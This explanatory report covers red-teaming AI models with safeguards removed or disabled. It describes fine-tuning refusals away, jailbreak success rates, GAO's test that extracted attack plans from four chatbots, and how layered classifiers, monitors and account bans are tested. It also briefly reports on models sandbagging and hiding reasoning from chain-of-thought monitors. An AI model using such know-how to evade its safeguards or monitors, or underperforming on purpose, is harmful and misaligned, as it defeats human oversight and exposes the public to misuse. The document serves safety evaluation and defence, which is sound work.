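# Expert Red-Teaming of AI Models Without Safety Guardrails: Benefits and Risks

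## Red-teaming, safeguards, and the models that lack them

Red-teaming means testing an AI model or system to find harmful abilities or flaws before others do. The term comes from computer security, where a red team imitates real attackers to find a system's weak points. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic red-team their models before release and bring in outside specialists, such as biologists, hackers, doctors and lawyers, for part of the work. These specialists usually test a version close to the one customers will get, which refuses requests such as help making a nerve agent. In some exercises, the developer gives them a version that does not refuse. This lets them see what the model can do without safeguards, but it also gives them temporary access to a tool that the developer would not sell to the public.

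Definitions of red-teaming vary in breadth. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, defines it as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it about as broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as stress-testing particular safeguards. It uses a separate term, subject-matter expert probing, for exercises in which experts try their own realistic tasks on a model and rate how useful its help is. The broader definitions cover both activities, even though stress-testing a safeguard requires it to be on and experts rating the model's help would rather have it off.

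Outside testers include individuals with relevant expertise, academic groups, and organisations that sell red-teaming as a service (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 1,000 hours of commercial red-teaming with Handshake and 500 with Mercor, on subjects from biological weapons to child safety. Another company, Irregular, ran its own private hacking challenges on the same model. Governments also have testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, whom The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

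Developers have their own red teams but also use outside red-teamers, partly for their independence and partly for their knowledge. A software engineer who reads an answer about growing a virus cannot tell whether the procedure would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to get worse, because people will need to know more to judge how risky a more capable model's output is. They also list information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread, among the drawbacks of red-teaming. A successful red-teamer produces such information more or less by definition.

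Experts in the dangerous fields mostly want to estimate uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. An alarming answer doesn't by itself show uplift, because the same information may be on the first page of a web search. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could manage with ordinary tools, so the size of the uplift stays unknown. The results also depend on the testers' instructions and access. Some developers give testers a list of risk areas and questions to cover first, while in open-ended testing the experts choose what to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a test that finds no problems as a sign of low risk, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

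### The safeguards in a finished product

Safeguards, also called guardrails, are measures that make a model refuse a request or that block its output. Developers layer several of them, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up.

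The first layer of safeguards is refusal training. A developer builds a language model by training it to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, to make it useful in conversation and to make it refuse harmful requests. This refusal is a pattern in the weights, with no separate mechanism to enforce it, and it sometimes fails. People look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and developers train against the ones they know. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the other layers to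 catch.

A developer can also keep dangerous documents out of the training data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a safeguard in its own right. If the filtering works, the model never learns the dangerous knowledge, so a tester who gets past its refusals still can't extract it.

Classifiers are separate models that read a model's inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological misuse, along with controls on who may be exempted from them. Exemptions are possible because a classifier is a separate program, so the developer can turn it off for one user and leave it on for everyone else without changing the model. Safeguards can also differ between products. Anthropic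 describes its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic has lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5.

A classifier typically checks an exchange as it happens, whereas monitoring systems can search across conversations for signs of misuse that no single exchange reveals. For Astra, OpenAI widened the span of activity it monitors for high-risk users. It also monitors the model itself for misbehaviour, and says that it now does so whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools such as a web browser, which requires significant computing power.

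The last safeguard is account enforcement. A developer can ban a user or restrict what the model will do for them. For example, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, monitoring and account enforcement may not be visible in a single exchange. A tester who gets an answer to one dangerous question has therefore found a gap in the refusals, and perhaps in the classifiers, but does not know whether the developer would have closed the account later.

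Refusal training and the filtering of training data both shape a model's weights, so every copy of the model carries their effects. Classifiers, monitoring and bans are services that the developer runs around the model, and they work only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. The developer keeps that control under structured access, where people use the model through a controlled interface and the weights stay with the developer. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a person who runs such a copy at home faces no filter or access rule, so the only protection is whatever the developer trained into the model or kept out of it.

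### Four things people call a model without guardrails

An unguarded model is any version or set-up of a model with some or all of these safeguards missing or switched off. The term covers at least four different cases, and confusing their results can lead to serious errors.

An early snapshot is a copy of a model saved during development, before some or all of its later training. It is the easiest option to obtain, since developers save copies as they go, but it may differ from the finished model in both safety and skill. A snapshot from before post-training has not been trained to refuse requests, but it has not been trained to follow instructions either, so testers can struggle to get useful work from it. An expert who gets poor help from such a snapshot learns little about the finished model, which could be considerably more capable.

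The best-known early exercise of this sort concerned GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum counted 41 of them, from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. They worked with early versions of the model and with versions whose safeguards OpenAI was still building. OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, had the experts test them, revised its guess, and repeated the process as it added safeguards. Some findings were simply about what GPT-4 could do. Red-teamers noticed that it could encrypt and decrypt text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encode a passage for another to decode. OpenAI did not consider the exercise a comprehensive evaluation of the risks.

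Microsoft, which wanted GPT-4 for its search engine, ran its own test after it learned of the model in October 2022. More than 20 of its specialists explored the raw model before Microsoft had added any safeguards, looking for as many kinds of failure as possible. Later, more than 50 specialists tested the Bing chat product with safeguards in place. They worked from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones, because many risks depend on what a company builds around a model.

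Ahmad and colleagues set out the trade-offs between stages in a table of access types, which OpenAI published in November 2024. A summary of the table follows.

| What testers get | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A model or snapshot before release, without safeguards | Shows abilities as they first emerge; can inform the earliest post-training | Harder to use and less helpful without post-training, so it generally falls short of the model's full abilities; does not match the product's safety; non-standard, so it may need separate technical resources |
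| A model before release, with some safeguards | Allows tests of refusals and of abilities that post-training adds; can inform the first system-level safeguards | Does not match the product's safety |
| A model before release, with safeguards in the model and in the system around it | Allows tests of some system-level safeguards and of abilities that post-training adds | May lack policy enforcement, detection and response, so it may not fully match the product |
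| The released product | Has the real safety profile, enforcement included; allows tests with connected tools | Findings arrive only after users have access |

The top row treats a model without safeguards as a model without post-training. That is accurate for many snapshots, but a developer can also give a model all the training that makes it useful and leave out, or undo, the part that makes it refuse. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access than the table covers might help with thorough elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task.

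The usual tool for this is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, so it answers harmful requests too. OpenAI post-trains its helpful-only models for this behaviour, and Anthropic's system card mentions a helpful-only version that exists during training alongside the ordinary one. Of the unguarded versions a developer can offer, a helpful-only model is probably the best guide to what someone could get from the finished model if every safeguard failed. OpenAI used helpful-only models when it asked a panel of biology experts to test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the guidance would help a novice and an expert like themselves. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether the model could run a political influence campaign by itself. That version fell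 well short. The ordinary version refused the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model could do them.

A helpful-only model cannot show how safe the product is. It is better understood as a related model than as the product with its safeguards removed, because the two may also differ in ways nobody intended. Training a model to comply with every request can make it more likely to agree with the user's beliefs, and some helpful-only models still occasionally refuse. A helpful-only version built from a snapshot taken halfway through training also has that snapshot's weaknesses.

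The least invasive option is for the developer to leave the model unchanged, including its refusal training, and disable some or all of the classifiers, monitoring and account enforcement for the testers' accounts. This requires no new training, and its great advantage is that testers use the same weights as customers. The drawback is that the model still refuses requests, so the set-up understates its abilities unless the testers can get past the refusals. Anthropic had this problem in 2023, when it spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the experts worked through a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and Anthropic had to teach them how to jailbreak the model. The results of such tests depend partly on the biologists' skill at jailbreaking, which they were not hired for.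 The set-up can also overstate what a member of the public could do, because someone who tried the same things on the public product might have lost their account on the first day.

Descriptions for general readers often don't specify which kind of model the testers used. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* says that the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions, which could describe a helpful-only model, a normal model with its classifiers off, or a mixture. Outside experts are also not the only people with access to lightly guarded models. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a complaint from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that laboratories have in many cases not deployed internal safeguards.

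### Models that testers strip themselves

The remaining kind starts as a finished model with safeguards. Testers fine-tune it, training it further on a small set of examples until it stops refusing. This requires the developer's cooperation if the model is closed, but only a download and some computing power if it is open-weight, so a fine-tuned open-weight model gives a realistic picture of what a malicious user could build.

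OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It fine-tuned the model adversarially to test whether an attacker could raise it to the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and evidence instead. It then changed the fine-tuning in response to their comments.

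Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much difference the stripping makes and whether the difference depends on the size of the model. They studied two open-weight families, Meta's Llama-3 in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (another word for weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 from 0.5 billion to 72 billion, and gave each model two scores. Accuracy, *a*, is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons-relevant knowledge. The questions are harmless in themselves, so that even a guarded model will answer them. Compliance, *c*, is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing; the biology set has 283 of these. The product of the two is the model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

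*E* = *a* × *c*

The safety gap is *E* after the removal of safeguards minus *E* before it.

Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to strip the Llama models of their safeguards. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. After fine-tuning, the models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which depended on model size and ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

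Calculating *E* from those round figures shows why the gap grows. At 5% compliance, *E* is about 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, so the two look equally harmless. At 95% compliance, the values are 0.52 and 0.81, because refusals no longer hide the larger model's greater knowledge. The real values are less neat, as not every stripped model reached 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that tests of guarded open-weight models mislead anyone who wants to know what an attacker could do with them, which seems right on this evidence.

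Stripping safeguards by fine-tuning can also degrade a model's answers, so that it misrepresents the original. An automated judge typically scored the fine-tuned Llamas' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before, with smaller losses in the larger models. This drop did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. A second removal technique, which involves no training, left answer quality about the same. A tester who fine-tunes clumsily may therefore end up with a model that complies with every request but performs worse than the original, and may then underreport the danger.

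These results date from 2025, when the models were no longer new, and cover two families with fairly light safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, *E*, is indirect. It multiplies knowledge on one set of questions by compliance on another, so it comes out too high if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Guessing alone would score 25% on questions with four options. The experiment did not measure uplift, because no person attempted anything with a model's help.

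Newer evidence on stripped models comes from a cruder test. In October 2026, The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported on a survey by the London group Tech against Terrorism, which gave 134 models 627 requests of the kind an attack planner might make. The group found that people can strip the safety measures from leading models within three days, and all 13 stripped models it tested failed. But 132 of the 134 models in the survey also gave at least some useful advice. Because almost no model passed, the 13 failures don't show how much difference the stripping made.

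## Why a refusal does not show what a model can do

When a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, it may be capable of a good explanation or it may know almost nothing about the subject. The refusal reads the same in both cases, so it is not evidence that the model cannot do the task. The main argument for testing unguarded models is that somebody may end up using whatever ability the model has despite its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, people can remove them, and someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy with no classifiers or account bans. The developer therefore has to know how great that ability is to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

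### What refusals hide

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss model. One test consists of long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, on which human experts score about 20%. The version meant for release scored about 0% because it always refused, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. OpenAI then trained the model to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, and it scored higher than the experts, though some of that gain was new skill.

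In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this error a false negative, meaning that a test fails to detect a dangerous capability the model has. In a false positive, evaluators overestimate what the model can do. Outsiders who can test only the public product are especially prone to false negatives, because its guardrails can hide the upper limit of the model's abilities and its usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials. More access and time should reduce both errors, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result before they report it.

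Removing the refusals might change what the model can do, in which case the test would describe a different model. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals to nearly 0% and kept the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though they had to adjust the training to do so. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3 models also kept their accuracy on chemistry questions after fine-tuning to remove refusals. However, both tests are multiple-choice, and multiple-choice scores did not show the drop in written answers that Dombrowski and colleagues found.

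A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals doesn't solve this, because a sandbagging model still answers, but worse than it could. One defence is to let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. OpenAI gave several outside organisations this access for GPT-5, on the grounds that some sandbagging might be visible only there. Charnock and colleagues point out that this access can also help testers tell a refusal from a real limit on the model's ability.

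The written reasoning may be misleading, though. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), models can learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave if developers train them against "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, so OpenAI put no such pressure on gpt-oss. Even so, poor performance by an unguarded model is weaker evidence than good performance. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating all such results as lower bounds and leaving a margin for abilities the testers failed to bring out.

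### How safeguards fail

This matters because safeguards sometimes fail. Bowen and colleagues list several ways people get around them, including jailbreaks, theft of the weights, and the fine-tuning services that some developers sell to customers of their closed models. Moderation on those services is supposed to stop customers from training the refusals away, but researchers have repeatedly defeated it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

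GAO also ran its own test in spring 2026. Without telling the developers, its investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack, using a mass-casualty bombing scenario for two of the chatbots and an electrical grid scenario for the other two. GAO published the results on 18 November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four platforms' safeguards intervened, with measures such as refusals, deleted information and account suspensions. The investigators still got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the plans largely viable, although it found mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place on one map and high walls that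 one plan did not account for.

A refusal rate may be a poor measure of protection against a persistent user. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. The safeguards had performed well by that count, but Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

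The tests have serious limits. GAO agreed with Anthropic that they involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the platforms. The investigators also filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these from ChatGPT's contributions. Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline without a model and so had not measured uplift. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO thought a controlled comparison would be useful but considered measuring any speed advantage outside the scope of its investigation. These limits are good reasons not to treat the results as an estimate of danger, but the tests still show that a determined tester got past the safeguards of four leading products. Anthropic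 did not dispute that this can happen, and told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can be defeated.

The companies also objected that the results were out of date. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and found it generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. No independent party has verified this, and a replay shows only how the new model handles questions written for the old one, whereas a real attacker would change tactics after a refusal. GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons, which makes outside checks harder. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

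Still, the companies are right that tests of safeguards go out of date quickly, since a developer can change a classifier at any time. But a model's abilities stay the same until someone trains it further, although testers may later find better ways to bring them out. A test done without safeguards therefore remains useful after the developer replaces them, as long as the underlying model is the same.

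Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so later repairs don't fix those copies. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, NBC News tried a jailbreak on both sizes of the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports that the two models gave explicit responses to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries, whereas OpenAI's closed GPT-5 refused in all 20 of its tests. The larger gpt-oss model had scored about 0% on the biology questions because it always refused.

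### How strong the safeguards need to be

An invented example makes the connection between ability and safeguards clearer. Suppose that a developer has a set of 100 hazardous tasks. The guarded model refuses 90 of them and gets 6 of the other 10 right. An unguarded version attempts all 100 and gets 60 right, namely the same 6 plus 54 of the 90 that the guarded model refused. Let *b* be the share of those 90 tasks on which somebody manages to get past the refusal. The number of correct answers this person can expect is

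6 + 54*b*

If nobody gets past any refusals, the total is 6. It rises to 11.4 at *b* = 0.1 and 33 at *b* = 0.5. It reaches 60 at *b* = 1, which is roughly the situation of someone who has the weights and has removed the refusals.

The formula assumes that whether a person gets past a refusal is unrelated to how well the model does the task, which may well be false. At *b* = 0.1, the person gets past the refusal on nine tasks, and the true total could be anything from 6 (if the model fails all nine) to 15 (if it gets all nine right).

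Extrapolating from the tasks that the guarded model attempts is not a reliable substitute for the unguarded test. It works here only because the example uses the same success rate for both, 6 out of 10 and 60 out of 100. Ten tasks are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%. A real model also tends to answer the mildest requests and refuse the most dangerous ones, so its performance on the mild requests may be a poor guide to what it can do with the dangerous ones.

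Suppose the developer will accept at most 20 correct answers. Its safeguards then have to keep *b* below about 0.26. Suppose it also has an older model that refuses 90 of the same 100 tasks and, when unguarded, gets only 10 of the 100 right. This older model would stay under the limit with no safeguards. Both models refuse 90% of the tasks, so the developer cannot tell from the refusal rate which one needs strong protection. In practice, nobody knows *b* in advance, and it can rise suddenly when someone publishes a new jailbreak. The developer can at least use the unguarded score to judge how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

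One objection to testing without safeguards is that the developer will not release the version it tested. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, used a near-final copy of gpt-oss. They describe its abilities as similar to those of the finished model, but warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with results for the release version. The objection is stronger for tests of an early snapshot. The sensible response is to test as late as possible and repeat the most important tests on the final weights. Testing only the guarded product would remove the mismatch, but refusals would again cause false negatives.

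### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, argue that companies should report both kinds of result because either can mislead on its own. They distinguish four combinations of the two.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Implication, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses consistently | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
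| No dangerous abilities found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities found | Refuses consistently | May be safe behind a controlled interface; the developer must protect the weights and make its safeguards highly reliable before it sells fine-tuning |
| Dangerous abilities found | Often complies | Not ready for any kind of release |

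They tested the scheme on four closed models of the time. They had no access to unguarded versions, so they used much the same two measures as Dombrowski and colleagues, testing ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and compliance with 39 openly dangerous ones. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the ability questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous questions and GPT-4o with about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on ability, at 55% and 45%.

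Whether a model was fit for release depends heavily on what level of accuracy is considered too dangerous. If 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o was not fit for release and o1 was acceptable only behind a controlled interface. If anything up to 80% is tolerable, all four models were acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals were only a warning about its successors. Bowen and colleagues don't present these as real safety assessments, and 39 questions would be a thin basis for one. Developers have also replaced all four models since. The exercise shows why a regulator would want both accuracy and refusal scores, since neither alone distinguishes o1 from both GPT-4o and Claude.

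One counterargument is that a developer needs to show only that a model can't do anything dangerous without its safeguards or that it refuses reliably with them, not both. Bowen and colleagues answer that testing should also help people plan for more capable models and for safeguard failures. The counterargument seems right for a single release of a weak model. But developers are finding it harder to rely on weakness, and by the summer of 2025 OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Once a model is that capable, the safety of its release depends on its safeguards, and testing without them shows how dangerous their failure could be.

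Reporting also creates security risks. A company that creates a helpful-only model solely for reporting has one more dangerous model to protect, and detailed results could help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues therefore accept that companies may publish only whether a model crossed a given threshold and give the methods and numbers to a government body in confidence. They would also give government agencies access to the unguarded models under strict security rules.

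According to an early 2025 survey of the industry, hardly any developers reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, Anthropic gave results only for a "low-refusal" version that it did not define precisely, and Meta published a single sentence about its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards. Practice has since improved somewhat. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI let outside cybersecurity and biosafety organisations test models both with and without safeguards.

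### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

With an open-weight model, a developer should assume that *b* will reach 1. So before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning could raise the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to the "High" level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models in general.

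Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained one version for biology, using expert material and practice with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because they considered the model far from "High" in that area and did not expect fine-tuning to get it there.

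The results in biology were mixed. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did well on written questions but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at this weakness. A useful comparison is OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High". The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

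All this effort achieved very little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack, every version scored 0% unless it got hints. Part of the explanation, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Developers learn the most from unguarded testing in areas where the guarded model refuses most often, which in this case was biology.

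OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score. This finding depended partly on timing, because OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and two of the strongest rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the study.

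If anything, the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's capabilities relative to the other models, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The finding that gpt-oss fell short of "High" is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's maximum abilities, since their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn against judging releases only by comparison with existing models. A series of open-weight models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a significant advance.

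Three outside reviewers assessed the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had an hour to question its authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger software around the model. It also stated its assumptions about poorly resourced attackers more clearly and improved its reporting of refusals.

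The most substantial change was a new test that the model could not have passed by remembering or looking up the answers. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. OpenAI kept 52 of these procedures and had 12 independent experts answer questions about them for comparison. It published its reasons for rejecting the other recommendations, three of which were highly urgent.

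A review of this kind can find a weak test or an unstated assumption, as this one evidently did. It is less able to show whether a cleverer attacker would have got more out of the model, because the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's own attempt. SecureBio tested the model that OpenAI had produced, so its tests would not have revealed abilities that different fine-tuning might have brought out.

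## Switching off some safeguards to test the others

Developers also use unguarded access to test the safeguards themselves. In a product with several layers of protection, the early layers hide the flaws of the later ones. If the model refuses a request, the output classifier has no harmful answer to catch, so testers can't tell whether it would have caught one. When they switch off the refusals or use a helpful-only model, many more harmful answers reach the classifier, which exposes more of its mistakes.

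### A product with three layers

Suppose a product has three layers of safeguards, which stop 90%, 80% and 50% of the attempts that reach them. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the first layer, 20 past the second and 10 past the third. With the first layer off, all 1,000 reach the second layer, 200 get past it, and 100 of those get past the third. For the same amount of work, testers have ten times as many failures of the later layers to study. Chance also affects the larger count proportionally less. If the testers repeated the exercise, the 10 would typically change by about 3, or nearly a third, and the 100 by 9 or 10, or about a tenth.

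If the first layer lets through 10% of attempts and the later layers let through 10%, the whole product will let through 1% only if the layers fail independently. They may not, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the refusals may well look innocent to a classifier too. Suppose the second layer still stops 80% of all 1,000 attempts but only 40% of the 100 that get past the first. Then 60 attempts reach the third layer and 30 get through, three times the 10 predicted. A test with the first layer off lets through 100 attempts whether or not the layers fail independently, so it cannot detect the problem. Testers need to run all the layers together, or record which layers would have stopped each attempt.

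Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same inputs. If the layers let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all attempts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For the first two layers of the example, *p*₁ is 0.1 and *p*₂ is 0.2, so the product is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. A correlation of one third adds 0.04, which gives 0.06, or 60 attempts in 1,000 getting past both layers. The second layer is still worth having because it stops 40 of the 100 attempts that the first one missed, though its 80% block rate suggests it would stop 80.

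Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Wherever their data allowed a comparison, the full set of safeguards let through more than the separate measurements predicted. They could not establish that the safeguards shared a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and any two safeguards will tend to fail on those. The strongest safeguard, a classifier, cut one automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget still succeeded 19% of the time. A safeguard's measured strength therefore applies only to a particular kind of attack. The models were old and weak by 2026 standards, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current products.

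Even with the right correlation, a developer could not be sure how safe a product is, because a real attacker adapts to the whole system. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), accepts red-teaming of either the combined safeguards or individual components as evidence, but the example suggests that a developer needs both kinds.

### Testing layers separately in practice

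OpenAI measured the biological safeguards one at a time for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the product's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, with training alone, the model responded safely to about 88% of a set of hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. A separate, fast classifier picked out 96% of biology-related content and passed it to a second model, the reasoning monitor, which caught about 84% of the dangerous content in its own test set.

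OpenAI tested each layer on a different set of examples, so multiplying these figures gives a poor estimate (roughly 2.4%) of the share of hard prompts that get a dangerous answer through. The monitor's set included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor. About a third of what the monitor flagged in that set was harmless, because it was tuned to miss as little as possible.

Account bans are awkward to test alongside other safeguards, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for weaknesses. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose that a hypothetical developer let testers keep their accounts, but tell them whenever it would have banned them and add a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team works out how long it takes to regain access after a ban. If a tester needs five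 hours to get an answer and would have lost three accounts, each taking four hours to replace, the recorded time is 17 hours.

Clymer and colleagues also use the helpful-only model to score the answers that testers obtain. A score of 0 means the answer is no help, and a score of 1 means it is as helpful as the helpful-only model's. This comparison separates answers that the safeguards weakened from answers that are poor because the model lacks the knowledge to do better.

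OpenAI tested its bans by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement system. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The result is encouraging for detection, but it gives little evidence about whether a banned attacker would stay out. In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch, a critic of the safety report, doubts that bans will be effective.

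### The UK institute's work with OpenAI

The fullest public account of this kind of testing concerns UK AISI, which began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, and OpenAI's internal policy on what counts as biological misuse. It could also read the monitor models' chain of thought to see why they had let something through. OpenAI switched off particular safeguards so that the institute could test others, and disabled the system that would have banned the institute's accounts.

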